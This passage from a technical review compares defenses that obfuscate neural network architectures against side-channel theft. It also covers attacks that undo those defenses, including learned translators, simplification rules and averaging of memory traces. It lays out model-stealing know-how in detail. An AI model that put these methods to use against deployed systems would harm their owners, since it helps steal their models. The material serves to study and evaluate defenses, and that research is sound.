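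The neighboring layers provide another check. The predictor estimates the 64 twice, as one layer's output channels and as the next layer's input channels. If the two estimates differ, Li and colleagues average them. An attacker could instead treat a large difference as a warning.

### Making the visible structure train badly

A thief can benefit from an obfuscated structure even if it looks nothing like the original, because a network trained from it may still be accurate. Li and colleagues left the question of how accurate to future work. Zhou and colleagues searched for changes that would minimize that accuracy.

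*ObfuNAS* assumes that the attacker reads the running network's structure perfectly, including its connections and activation functions, but does not learn its weights. It also assumes that the attacker has similar training data and trains as well as the owner. The attacker then gets the obfuscated structure, which Zhou and colleagues call the mask, and trains it from scratch. A better predictor of the structure would not help the attacker, because the assumed one makes no mistakes.

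The paper's opening example is a network with 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The mask that differed most from it reached 93.02% after training, so the thief would have ended up with a better network than the owner's.

#### Why an equivalent network can train worse

A function-preserving rewrite gives the owner a new network structure along with weights that make it compute the same function as the original. The thief starts with random weights and has to train them, which may be harder in the new structure.

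A defender can make a stolen structure harder to train by replacing a skip connection with a convolution that copies its input. With 128 channels and a 3×3 kernel, the convolution has 147,456 weights, of which the defender sets 128 to one and the rest to zero. A thief who trains the same structure starts with random values for all of them, so the convolution scrambles the feature map that the skip connection would have passed on unchanged. ResNets have skip connections because very deep networks are hard to train without them.

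The seven rewrites in *ObfuNAS* fall into three groups. Three make the network bigger by widening it, deepening it or enlarging its kernels. Two replace skip connections and average pooling with convolutions. The last two add shortcuts, or side branches that contain an operation, and the owner cancels both with zeros.

An added shortcut can interfere with training even though it has no weights of its own. Suppose two layers read the same input $x$ and the network adds their outputs. With a single weight in each, the result is $y = w_1 x + w_2 x$. The defender adds a shortcut from the output of the first layer to the input of the second. The owner multiplies the shortcut by zero, but a thief who doesn't know this trains

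$$y = w_1 x + w_2 (w_1 x + x) = (w_1 + w_2 + w_1 w_2)\,x.$$

Training adjusts each weight according to the rate at which the output changes with it. In the original network, that rate is $x$ for both weights. With the shortcut, each weight's rate depends on the other weight. The rate for $w_1$ is $(1 + w_2)x$, so training doesn't adjust $w_1$ when $w_2$ is −1.

A bigger network can also train better because it can represent more complex patterns, which is why *Net2Net* enlarged networks. The defender therefore has to test, for each structure, whether a rewrite hurts the thief.

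#### The search and its benchmarks

The search uses an evolutionary algorithm to find the mask with the lowest accuracy after training. It limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) the network performs. Unlike NeurObfuscator's score, this limit does not penalize using less than the budget.

Training every candidate would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues used three collections of networks with accuracies that were already available or quick to estimate:

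- NAS-Bench-101 lists the accuracy of 423,000 small networks after training on CIFAR-10;
- NAS-Bench-301 uses a model to predict the CIFAR-10 accuracy of about 10¹⁸ networks;
- AlphaNet is one large trained network that contains many smaller ones, for ImageNet's larger photographs in a thousand classes.

An owner whose design is not in such a collection would have to train many masks or build a predictor of their accuracy. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much work either option would take.

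Each collection allows only some of the rewrites, because a mask has to belong to the collection too. AlphaNet allows only the rewrites that make a network bigger. Its activation function, swish, multiplies $x$ by $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and, like GELU, rules out deepening with layers that apply the activation a second time. So Zhou and colleagues gave the added layers a fake swish that computes $t = 1 + e^{-x}$ and returns $x \cdot t/t$, which equals $x$. It uses similar operations to real swish, so it should take about as long. However, a compiler could simplify $t/t$ to 1. In single precision, $e^{-x}$ also overflows when $x$ is below about −88, and infinity divided by infinity is not a number.

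#### Accuracy loss and added arithmetic

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with no limit on the amount of arithmetic. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also chose masks by how much their structure differed from the original's, a method they call NeurObfuscator.

| Network | Original accuracy | ObfuNAS mask | Added FLOPs | Most different mask | Added FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, no. 1 | 84.61% | 82.65% | 0% | 87.11% | 437% |
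| NAS-Bench-101, no. 2 | 89.63% | 87.02% | 14% | 91.73% | 326% |
| NAS-Bench-101, no. 3 | 93.67% | 92.94% | 0% | 93.53% | 19% |
| NAS-Bench-301, no. 1 | 92.86% | 91.74% | 50% | 92.87% | 3% |
| NAS-Bench-301, no. 2 | 93.81% | 92.46% | 47% | 93.76% | 6% |
| NAS-Bench-301, no. 3 | 94.46% | 93.14% | 31% | 94.41% | 2% |
| NAS-Bench-301, no. 4 | 94.69% | 93.68% | 20% | 95.65% | 6% |

(The 95.65% in the last row is probably a misprint for 94.65%. A second table in the paper gives that accuracy for a mask with exactly the same amount of arithmetic, and the text says that these masks lost at most 0.05 points.)

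The thief lost between 0.7 and 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. On NAS-Bench-101, shortcuts caused much of the loss, including all of it on the first and third networks. On NAS-Bench-301, nearly all of the loss came from replacing pooling and skip connections with convolutions. Larger kernels alone changed accuracy there by at most 0.05 points.

The method had almost no effect on AlphaNet. Across its eight networks, the masks ranged from 0.37 points worse than the original to 0.16 points better, and used 12 to 39% more arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlphaNet's skip connections make larger versions easy to train. They also note that AlphaNet's owners trained the small and large versions together. The test therefore did not measure what happens when a thief trains a mask from random weights.

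Zhou and colleagues' comparison with NeurObfuscator is not fully direct, because they left out the fusion and schedule changes and the latency limit. As a result, some of the masks do four or five times as much arithmetic as the original network, and Li and colleagues would have rejected them as too slow. The comparison does show that structural difference is a poor guide to how well a mask trains.

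Two percentage points may matter to a company that competes on accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues argue that even one point is a lot in architecture search. But a thief who has no other design might accept 87% accuracy instead of 89.6%. The extra arithmetic would also make the stolen network slower, but the owner has to do the same extra arithmetic on every run.

A thief who knew the defense could try to remove the additions. Every network in NAS-Bench-101 repeats one small pattern of layers with at most nine connections, so there are at most 512 ways to keep or drop connections, and many of them would disconnect the pattern. For the two masks that contain only added shortcuts, one of the resulting versions is the original. Training a few hundred small networks would take a lot of compute but is feasible, and the most accurate one would probably be the original or one as good. The thief could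 also give each shortcut an adjustable scale, so that training could reduce it to zero.

### Making layers look alike

NeurObfuscator tunes its changes to particular predictors, but an attacker may use different ones. In *DNN-Alias*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023) propose a score that doesn't use a predictor. They argue that attacks work because each type of layer leaves a distinctive trace, so no attack could tell the layers apart if their traces all looked alike.

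The tool uses branching, skipping and deepening. It runs each candidate on the GPU and records the clock cycles, memory reads and memory writes of every program. For each of these features, it calculates the standard deviation across the $N$ programs in the trace,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \bar{x})^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the value for program $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average. A lower value means more similar programs. In one example, obfuscating ResNet-20 reduced the standard deviation of the cycle counts from 80,321 to 54,448, or by 32%.

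The standard deviation can fall without making the layers harder to tell apart. Suppose one layer takes 100 units of time and another takes 10, giving a standard deviation of 63.6. If the defender splits each into two equal parts, the trace shows times of 50, 50, 5 and 5, and the standard deviation falls to 26.0. The parts of the first layer still take ten times as long as those of the second, so an attacker can separate them as easily as before. Dividing the standard deviation by the average would reduce this problem and stop the feature with the largest numbers from dominating the sum.

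#### The search

The genetic algorithm is similar to NeurObfuscator's, with 16 candidates and about 20 generations. The first candidates are random, with each layer having a 50% chance of getting each of the three rewrites. On average, one layer in eight starts with none and one in eight with all three.

The search tries to minimize

$$F = \sum_{\text{features}} s \cdot \left(\frac{T - (1+B)T^*}{T^*}\right)^2.$$

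As printed, this score has a more serious fault than NeurObfuscator's. A candidate whose latency exactly equals the budget scores zero, the best possible score, however different its layers look. With a 20% budget, a candidate with a total standard deviation of 80,000 and a latency one percentage point from the budget scores 80,000 × 0.01² = 8. A second candidate, with a standard deviation of 54,000 and a latency five points from the budget, scores 135. The search would keep the first, although its layers look less alike. Adding a small constant to the squared term, as Li and colleagues do, would correct this.

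The score saves the owner from having to profile thousands of random networks and train predictors before starting. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore call the method hardware-independent, though the search still measures every candidate on a particular GPU, and another GPU could favor different changes.

#### Results against an ordinary predictor

The tests used an RTX 2080 Ti, networks for 32×32 images, and attacker's predictors trained on 5,000 random networks. After obfuscation with a 20% latency budget, the LER on 700 other random networks ranged from 0.3 to 3.5. For these networks, the paper reports a value of 1.2 from a linear regression rather than a plain average.

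The paper's headline average of 2 is closer to the results on four standard networks, VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. Their average LER was 0.05 without a defense, 1.7 with a 20% budget and 1.96 with a 60% budget.

The same experiment shows how much of this error comes from the predictor's misreading. Ahmadi and colleagues also compared the obfuscated networks directly with the originals, and the average LER was only 0.1. The edit distance between the predicted and original sequences can't exceed the distance from the prediction to the obfuscated network plus the distance from there to the original. Averaged over both budgets, the predictor's error on the network that actually ran was therefore at least 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7, so more than nine-tenths of the protection depends on the predictor's mistakes.

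An attacker who recovered the obfuscated structure without mistakes would also get a useful structure. Ahmadi and colleagues trained the obfuscated VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs (passes through the training images), and it did as well as the original. But the structure the predictor produced failed to train and ended up 75% less accurate.

The researchers then used the stolen structures as substitutes for VGG-11 to make doctored images that VGG-11 would misclassify. The success rate was 98% with the undefended structure and 0.2% with the one that the predictor extracted after obfuscation. But ResNet-34, which anyone can download, reached 88% without a memory trace. An attacker whose stolen structure failed could use ResNet-34 instead, so in this test the defense would reduce the attacker's success rate by ten percentage points at most.

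#### Whether the number of layers stays visible

Making layers look alike does not hide how many there are. If every entry in a trace were identical, the attacker could no longer tell a convolution from a pooling layer but could still count the entries. On an accelerator, read-after-write dependencies would still mark the boundaries between layers.

The rewrites change the number of layers, but apparently not by much. The edit distance between two sequences is at least the difference in their lengths, so an average LER of 0.1 between the obfuscated and original networks means their lengths differed by at most 10% on average.

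ResNet-20 has 19 convolutions and one fully connected layer, apart from pooling and softmax. Suppose the obfuscated version has 22 layers, and an attacker counts them correctly but can't identify any. If the attacker guesses that all 22 are convolutions, correcting the guess takes two deletions and one substitution, for an LER of 0.15, much lower than the predictor's average of 1.8. Counting is harder on a GPU, where one layer may run as several programs, but an attacker can learn how the library usually splits layers into programs.

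To hide the number of layers, a defender could add layers until every network had the same number. VGG-11 would need 21 extra layers to match ResNet-32, which would add far more latency than obfuscation tools normally allow. Adding a random number of layers would add less latency but still give the attacker an upper limit on the original depth.

### What each search leaves exposed

A search that chooses changes to fool particular predictors may do little to hide information those predictors did not use. Shrivastava and Sarangi tested their own implementation of NeurObfuscator against an attack based on memory addresses. They measured how much the trace still revealed through the amount of memory traffic and the distance between a write and the later read. NeurObfuscator's correlation scores were 0.959 for traffic and 0.807 for distance, compared with 0.211 and 0.298 for a random baseline.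 Li and colleagues designed NeurObfuscator for GPUs and for attackers who cannot see memory addresses, so the test falls outside its intended setting. The high scores are still a reason not to rely on it for an accelerator with an exposed memory bus.

*ObfuNAS* leaves the running network fully visible and only lowers the accuracy a thief gets by training a copy of what they see. The attacker still learns roughly what family the network belongs to. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could use a mask as a substitute network to make doctored images, which doesn't necessarily require the original accuracy. Substitutes from the right family helped considerably with this in DeepSniffer's experiments.

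DNN-Alias does not account for how well the visible structure trains, and in the VGG-11 test that structure trained as well as the original. Hiding the number of layers or the memory addresses they use does not improve its score either.

It is less clear how well a thief could train a structure that NeurObfuscator produced. Zhou and colleagues found that the most different masks often trained better than the originals. In *NeuroUnlock*, however, Ahmadi and colleagues trained an obfuscated VGG-11 for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy stayed near 10%, no better than guessing. Their original VGG-11 reached only 70%, which is low for that network, so the training settings may have been poor. VGG-11 also has no skip connections to help a deeper version train. This one failed run doesn't rule out success by a determined thief, who could try other learning rates or train for longer.

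None of these three tools combines the two objectives, but a defender could. The search could discard any mask that trains as well as the original, then choose from the rest the one that causes the most errors in predictors trained on obfuscated networks. A thief who misread the trace would get the wrong structure, and even a correct reading would yield one that trains to lower accuracy than the original. The defender would have to estimate the trained accuracy of many masks and retrain the predictors as the search changed its choices.

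### Comparing the costs

Ahmadi and colleagues ran NeurObfuscator for *NeuroUnlock* and got very different results from those of Li and colleagues. The reported figures, 2% added latency for NeurObfuscator and 1.4 times the original latency for DNN-Alias, therefore may not show that NeurObfuscator adds only a twentieth as much latency.

| | NeurObfuscator, original test | NeurObfuscator, later test | DNN-Alias |
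|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | ResNet-18 | VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20, ResNet-32 | the same four |
| Image size | 224×224 | 32×32 | 32×32 |
| GPU | RTX-3090 | RTX 2080 Ti | RTX 2080 Ti |
| Latency budget | 2% | not given | 20% and 60% |
| Reported latency | 1.02 times | 1.37 times | about 1.4 times |
| Average LER | 2.44 | 0.64 | 1.7 and 1.96 |

In the later test, NeurObfuscator added about eighteen times as much latency as in the earlier test and caused about a quarter of the error. Its results differ between the two tests as much as the results of the different tools do.

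The budget, which the user chooses, explains much of the reported latency increases, because both scoring formulas favor candidates that come close to it. Li and colleagues got a latency increase of 2% because they set a budget of 2%. The DNN-Alias tests had budgets of 20% and 60%, which average 40%, so the reported 1.4 times may reflect those settings. Ahmadi and colleagues also measured 13% more time for memory reads, 40% more for writes and 25% less for computation, but they don't explain how these combine into 1.4.

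The size of the network also matters, because starting a program on a GPU takes a few microseconds however small the program is. If each start takes five microseconds, the extra start from splitting a layer in two adds 1% to the running time of a 500-microsecond layer and 20% to that of a 25-microsecond layer. A network for 32×32 images has much smaller layers than one for 224×224 images, so the same change is likely to slow it down proportionally more. A faster GPU has a similar effect because it shortens the arithmetic but not necessarily the startup time.

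The FLOP counts in *ObfuNAS* can't be converted into latency either. Splitting a convolution by output channels adds no multiplications, yet it increased latency by 21 to 27% in tests by Li and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues count the added shortcuts as 0% extra FLOPs, but the chip still has to read an extra feature map and add it.

In one experiment, Ahmadi and colleagues ran NeurObfuscator and DNN-Alias on the same GPU, using the four standard networks and budgets of 20% and 60%. DNN-Alias produced an LER 2.5 times as high on average. This is surprising, because NeurObfuscator searches for a high LER directly and DNN-Alias does not. NeurObfuscator may have optimized against different predictors from those in the final test, or its search may have stopped at a poor solution. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal running times, since both scores allow a candidate to miss the budget. A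 clearer comparison would plot the LER against the measured latency of each obfuscated network, using predictors that neither search had used.

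## Attacks that learn to undo the obfuscation

Obfuscation tools choose from a short list of published changes. An attacker who has a copy of a tool can run it on many networks, compare each one before and after, and train a model to reverse the changes. Ahmadi and colleagues presented such an attack, NeuroUnlock, at a conference in July 2022. It treats the obfuscated network as a sentence in a foreign language and the original network as its translation.

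### How NeuroUnlock works

Like DeepSniffer, the attack starts with a predictor that reads the trace and lists the layers that seem to have run. A translator then turns that list into a guess at the original network.

Ahmadi and colleagues trained both models on randomly generated networks for 32×32 images. Each network started with 4 to 12 convolutional layers and 1 to 4 fully connected ones, followed by a classification layer and a softmax. They then turned some of the convolutions into pooling layers and replaced about one in six with a block from ResNet or MobileNet. They trained the predictor, an average of five recurrent networks, on 5,000 of these networks without any defense applied. They obfuscated another 2,000 and used 80% of them to train the translator.

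The translator represents each layer as six text entries giving its type, input channels, output channels, kernel width, stride and padding, so the 64-to-128-channel layer from the earlier sections becomes "conv2d 64 128 3 1 1". An encoder reads the whole list, which can hold up to 500 entries, or about 80 layers, and a decoder writes out the original network one entry at a time. At each step, an attention mechanism gives the decoder a weighted average of the encoder's results, so it can draw on the relevant part of a long list.

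Exact channel counts make some rewrites easy to spot in this format. If the defender splits the example layer by output channels, the list contains "conv2d 64 64 3 1 1" twice, followed by a layer with 128 input channels. A layer with 64 output channels can't supply 128 inputs on its own, so the mismatch reveals the split.

### What the attacker needs

Ahmadi and colleagues assume an attacker with privileged access to the computer that runs the network, which allows accurate readings from the GPU's performance counters. Such an attacker could often copy the network out of memory instead, unless other protections prevented it. The attacker can also send images to the network and see its answers, and has a public set of training images and the obfuscation tool.

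They also assume that the attacker recovers every layer's dimensions perfectly. They justify this by citing the roughly 98% accuracy of DeepSniffer's size estimates, but that figure is for the sizes of feature maps in undefended networks. Channel counts are harder to recover, and Li and colleagues designed half of NeurObfuscator's changes to disguise them. NeuroUnlock was tested against only the other half, which disguises the sequence of layers. It is also unclear which dimensions the translator receives when the predictor reports a layer that never ran, since such a layer has no true dimensions.

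Ahmadi and colleagues also leave unclear what the translator was trained on. They say in one place that it learned from the predictor's readings of obfuscated networks, and in another that it learned from layer lists taken from the networks' program files. A translator trained on the readings can learn to correct the predictor's regular mistakes as well as undo the rewrites. One trained only on the files never sees those mistakes and will probably pass many of them on.

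### How much of the sequence it recovered

The table gives the average layer error rate (LER) before and after translation. It includes ReDLock, a defense that Ahmadi and colleagues proposed in the same paper. The tests used an RTX 2080 Ti, with 200 random networks for each defense and four standard networks: VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32.

| Defense | Test networks | LER of the predictor's list | LER after translation |
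|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | random | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| NeurObfuscator | standard | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| ReDLock | random | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| ReDLock | standard | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Against NeurObfuscator, the translator removed two-thirds of the error on random networks and about half on the standard ones. An LER of 0.31 still means about six mistakes in a sequence of 20 layers, so the abstract's phrase "recovering the architecture" somewhat overstates the result. The standard networks may have been harder because the two ResNets are deeper than most of the training networks.

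On the standard networks, the translator's output had an LER of about 0.7 against the predictor's list, more than twice its LER against the original network. The translator therefore made large changes to the list, and they brought it closer to the original network.

Ahmadi and colleagues don't report how well an attacker could do without a trace. Suppose the random networks contained only ordinary convolutions and fully connected layers, with every allowed number of each equally likely. If the score compares only layer types, an attacker who always guessed eight convolutions and two fully connected layers, plus the classification layer and softmax, would have an average LER of about 0.24. A fixed guess would do worse on the actual test networks, which also contained pooling layers and ready-made blocks. Still, without a reported baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement to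 0.20 came from the trace and how much from the translator's knowledge of typical random networks.

### Why NeurObfuscator was slower in this test

NeurObfuscator increased latency by 37% on the four standard networks, compared with the 2% budget in its own paper. The most likely reason is a larger budget, though Ahmadi and colleagues don't state the one they used. The small size of the networks can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues ran the same four on a GTX-1660, including with a 2% budget.

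They may also have left out selective fusion, which Li and colleagues found to be one of the two most effective changes for a given latency. Their description of the tool covers branching, skipping and deepening, but not selective fusion. If so, the search would have had to add layers that increase latency more to cause the same error.

The published results therefore don't show how well NeuroUnlock would work against a network obfuscated within a 2% budget. The translator would have fewer rewrites to undo, but more of the error might come from misread layers, which could be harder to correct.

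### ReDLock

Ahmadi and colleagues attribute NeuroUnlock's success to predictable patterns in NeurObfuscator's choices. ReDLock instead chooses at random, applying branching, skipping and deepening to each layer with a 50% chance each. It makes 20 versions of a network this way, attacks each with the ordinary predictor, and keeps the one with the highest LER. DNN-Alias later used the same 50% draws to generate its first candidates.

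The resulting networks took about twice as long to run as the originals. This is close to the increase estimated from Li and colleagues' single-layer measurements, which averages between 65% and 134% if each rewrite is applied to half the layers and the overheads add up. Ahmadi and colleagues call ReDLock's latency "slightly higher" than NeurObfuscator's, but ReDLock adds 100%, compared with 37% for NeurObfuscator.

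By the same probabilities, a network with ten convolutional and fully connected layers would gain at least 15 layers. Counting its softmax, the sequence would grow from 11 entries to at least 26, so a perfect reading of the obfuscated network would have an LER of about 1.4 or higher. The predictor's LER was only 0.74, or about eight edits, so its list could have had at most 19 entries. It must have missed many of the added layers, unless ReDLock made fewer changes than described.

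The predictor had trained only on undefended networks. If it trained on ReDLock's output, it would probably find more of the added layers, making its lists longer and raising their LER. But the translator would then work from a more accurate list of the layers that ran, so the final LER could fall.

#### The 2.16-fold claim

Ahmadi and colleagues report in their abstract that ReDLock is 2.16 times as resilient to NeuroUnlock as NeurObfuscator is, but this figure doesn't match the ratios of the average LERs. After translation, ReDLock's LER was 0.60 on the random networks and NeurObfuscator's was 0.20, a ratio of 3. On the standard networks, the LERs were 0.64 and 0.31, a ratio of 2.06. Rounding can't explain the difference, because it could raise the standard-network ratio to only 2.11 (0.645 divided by 0.305). The figure could be an average of the separate ratios for the four standard networks,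 but the paper doesn't confirm this. Ahmadi and colleagues also express the advantage as "46%," which appears to be 1 divided by 2.16.

The two defenses have very different overheads, whatever the exact ratio, so ReDLock's higher LER could come from its random choices or simply from making more changes. Running both tools at the same measured latency would help separate these explanations.

### Whether randomness leaves anything to learn

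In Ahmadi and colleagues' results, the translator lowered ReDLock's LER by 19% on random networks and 14% on standard ones. This is evidence against their claim that ReDLock has no obfuscation patterns and so "cannot be learned by ML algorithms." NeurObfuscator's choices are also not fully predictable, because its search starts from random candidates. Li and colleagues averaged three runs for each result because the outcome varied.

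More importantly, a random choice between known rewrites doesn't make the rewrites themselves hard to recognize. Take a small network with two 3×3 convolutions, from 3 to 64 channels and from 64 to 128, followed by a fully connected layer with 10 outputs. (Pooling and activations are left out.) Suppose the random draw deepens the first convolution, splits the second and adds a skipping layer after it. An attacker who sees the exact dimensions and connections gets this list:

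| Layer | Dimensions | Input |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3→64, 3×3 | the image |
| B | 64→64, 1×1 | A |
| C | 64→64, 3×3 | B |
| D | 64→64, 3×3 | B |
| E | 128→128, 3×3 | C and D joined; the network adds E's output back to this input |
| F | 128→10, fully connected | the sum |

The attacker can simplify the list with three rules:

- Remove a 1×1 convolution that has equal numbers of input and output channels and directly follows another convolution.
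- Merge convolutions that have the same input and kernel width and whose outputs the network joins.
- Remove a single convolution whose output the network adds back to its input.

The rules remove B, merge C and D into a 64→128 convolution, and remove E, which leaves the original network. Each rule depends only on a layer and its immediate neighbors, so it works wherever the defender puts the rewrite. Nobody can predict which layers the random draw will change, but the finished network contains those changes.

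#### What remains ambiguous

Some networks contain layers of the same form by design. B could be a real layer, for example, in which case the original had four layers instead of three. The attacker can estimate how likely this is. Suppose designers put such a layer after 2% of their convolutions (a figure chosen only for illustration), while ReDLock adds one after half of them. If the attacker sees exactly one, there are two explanations:

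- B is real and ReDLock added nothing, with probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.
- B is not real and ReDLock added it, with probability 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49.

The chance that B is real is therefore 0.01/0.50, or 2%. Several such layers would leave more candidates, but their probabilities would be far from equal.

A thief can safely merge C and D and train the merged version even if the designer used two parallel convolutions, because a single convolution with 128 output channels can compute everything the two smaller ones could.

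The ambiguity is greater when the attacker can't see the connections. Performance counters don't reveal them, and the layer descriptions in NeuroUnlock's lists have no field for them. Without that information, E looks like any other 128→128 convolution, and both VGG networks and ResNets contain many real layers with equal numbers of input and output channels.

ResNet-20, for instance, has six identical 3×3 convolutions from 16 to 16 channels near its start. If ReDLock adds a 3×3 skipping layer after half of them, the list shows nine in a row. For an attacker who doesn't know the true number $n$, the chance of seeing nine is

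$$P(9 \mid n) = \binom{n}{9-n}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

If all values of $n$ are equally likely beforehand, this gives the following probabilities:

| True number of layers | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after seeing nine | 23% | 47% | 25% | 5% | 0.3% |

Six is the attacker's best guess, and it has a 95% chance of being within one layer of the true number. An attacker who also knows that ResNets use these layers in pairs can rule out the odd numbers, which raises the probability of six to 91%. The calculation ignores ReDLock's selection of the best of 20 versions, which would favor draws with more added layers. Since the attacker owns the tool, they can measure that bias and correct for it.

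This kind of ambiguity may explain part of ReDLock's advantage over NeurObfuscator. If so, the advantage should shrink against an attacker who sees enough memory addresses to follow the connections. A defender who wants the ambiguity to last should prefer additions with the same dimensions and connections as the real layers around them.

The size of the training set probably mattered too. The 2,000 obfuscated networks apparently covered both defenses, which would leave about 800 training pairs for each. An attacker could easily make more. Producing a ReDLock network takes 20 measurements, while a search like NeurObfuscator's, with 16 candidates and 20 generations, takes roughly 320. If the attacker trains on layer lists from program files and skips the selection step, making a pair takes no GPU measurements. The LERs of 0.60 and 0.64 therefore describe one fairly small translator and are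 not a limit on what such attacks can achieve.

### DNN-Alias against the same attack

DNN-Alias, which searches for changes that make layers look alike in the trace, came a year later. Ahmadi and colleagues tested NeuroUnlock against it on the same four standard networks. The average LER fell from 1.8 before translation to 0.9 after, according to the results section. Their summary of key results gives 1.1 instead, and they don't explain the difference.

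They conclude that DNN-Alias is about three times as robust as NeurObfuscator, whose LER after translation was 0.31. But the translator halved the LER for DNN-Alias, much as it had for NeurObfuscator, so DNN-Alias's higher final LER is largely due to its higher starting LER.

It is also unclear whether the DNN-Alias tests gave the attacker a fair chance. NeuroUnlock relies on pairs of networks made with the tool whose obfuscation it is meant to undo. Ahmadi and colleagues list GPU access, the network's answers and training data among the attacker's resources, but not the obfuscation tool, and they don't say that they retrained the translator on networks obfuscated with DNN-Alias. If it was trained only on NeurObfuscator's output, the result shows that one translator doesn't transfer well to another tool, which is a much weaker finding than resistance to an attacker who knows the defense.

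Retraining the predictor might be even more effective, since nearly all of DNN-Alias's protection comes from misread layers.

### What a thief can do with the result

Ahmadi and colleagues also tested whether the recovered structures were useful, but only for VGG-11. They trained each structure for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 images, using VGG-11's outputs as labels. The structure recovered from NeurObfuscator was 1.4% less accurate than the original, which reached 70%, and the accuracy of both leveled off after about ten epochs. The structure recovered from DNN-Alias was 10% less accurate than the original, and its accuracy took about eight epochs longer to level off.

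The structure that ReDLock produced could be trained without NeuroUnlock, though more slowly than the original. A thief who wants a working copy might therefore not need to undo ReDLock. The structure that NeurObfuscator produced failed to train at all.

The other test used the structures as substitutes to make doctored images that VGG-11 would misclassify. The table combines the results from both papers.

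| Substitute for VGG-11 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original structure | 98% |
| ResNet-34, publicly available | 88% |
| Recovered from NeurObfuscator | 75%, or 51.7% on average |
| Recovered from DNN-Alias | 51% |
| Inception-V3, publicly available | 48% |
| Recovered from ReDLock | 40% |
| GoogleNet, publicly available | 14% |
| Before NeuroUnlock, any of the three defenses | 0.2–0.3% |

Ahmadi and colleagues give both figures for NeurObfuscator without explaining how they relate. The 75% may be the best result from several trials.

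The improvement from 0.3% to 75% is less impressive than it looks because the NeurObfuscator structure behind the 0.3% had learned nothing. An attacker would notice its 10% accuracy and try a different substitute. The public ResNet-34 also did better than every recovered structure.

The results show that an attacker can build a useful substitute even when the LER is high. DNN-Alias's LER averaged about 1 after NeuroUnlock, roughly the level that Ahmadi and colleagues treat as secure, yet half of the doctored images made with the recovered VGG-11 structure worked. Ahmadi and colleagues don't give VGG-11's own LER in the text, so it may have been below the average.

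### Later work

The results for NeuroUnlock, ReDLock and DNN-Alias come from largely the same researchers, who used the same GPU model and the same four standard networks. No other group appears to have published a replication of NeuroUnlock or ReDLock, although the code for both is public. NeuroUnlock lists transformers and larger image sets as future work.

*Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2024) presented the two-phase attack on networks with fused operators. *Streamlining DNN obfuscation to defend against model stealing attacks* (Sun, Lam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defense in response to the rise of learning-based attacks.

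The most precise recent readings come from a different side channel, the time each instruction takes to run. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) attacks networks inside Intel SGX, a protected area of a processor that even the operating system cannot read. The attacker controls the operating system, interrupts the program after almost every instruction and records how long each one took. The attack first works out which functions ran, then which blocks of code ran inside them, and finally which layers would produce that sequence. It recovered the structures of randomly generated networks with 93.6 to 97.3% accuracy, depending on which of three software libraries ran them.

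Those figures are for unobfuscated networks. But the layers that an obfuscation tool adds also run real code, so an attack of this kind should be able to find most of them. The attacker would then have a nearly correct list of the layers that ran, which is what simplification rules like those for the small network above require.

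## Attacks that average over runs and use outside knowledge

NeuroUnlock is designed to undo a defense using a single trace. An attacker who can run the network thousands of times can also average the traces to remove random variation. In their 2024 NeuroPlug paper, Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that averaging, a leaked design constant and some knowledge of ordinary networks together are enough to break every earlier defense they examined. Their own defense, NeuroPlug, adds noise to a layer's traffic and multiplies the traffic by an unknown factor.

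### Averaging away the noise

Let $X$ be the memory traffic that a layer really needs and $N$ the extra traffic that the defense adds in one run. The attacker observes

$$Y = X + N.$$

$X$ depends only on the layer, so it is the same in every run. If $N$ varies, the average of $Y$ over many runs approaches $X$ plus the mean of $N$. The same reasoning applies to running time, the number of times the chip reads each address, and the distance between a write and the later read.

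In the paper's example, a defense adds noise with a mean of 22,400 to the first layer of VGG-16. The layer reads a 224×224 color image, or 150,528 values, so the average observed traffic approaches 172,928 as the number of runs grows. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5,000, the typical error of the average over $n$ runs is $5{,}000/\sqrt{n}$.

| Runs | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
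| Typical error | 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 20 |

An attacker can sometimes estimate $X$ more accurately from the lowest observation than from the average. If the number of dummy accesses is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 44,800, the mean is still 22,400, and the average over 1,000 runs has a typical error of about 410. The lowest of the 1,000 observations would be only about 45 above $X$, and the attacker would not need to know the mean number of dummy accesses.

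An attacker can sometimes get a similar benefit from a single run, because a chip processes a layer in nested loops and its real accesses repeat at regular intervals. *SparseLock*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, used a Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies, to analyze the order in which an accelerator fetched data blocks for VGG-16's first layer. The result showed three clear peaks, one for each loop, which revealed the loop sizes. Irregular dummy accesses would spread across all frequencies, so a moderate number would probably leave the peaks visible.

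### Leaked constants

If the mean of the noise is not zero, the attacker has to find and subtract it. Shrivastava and Sarangi assume that the designers built the mean into the chip and that an employee leaks it. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A mean built into every chip is not a key, because the owner cannot change it and one leak exposes all the chips.

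The attacker may not need an insider. In the example, the attacker supplies the image and so knows that the layer reads 150,528 values. Subtracting that from the average of 172,928 gives the added mean of 22,400. If the chip uses the same mean for every layer, the attacker can subtract it from the other layers' averages too.

A designer could make the noise depend on the input image or on tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that this does not help much, because an attacker can use many images and many chips.

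### Common layer shapes

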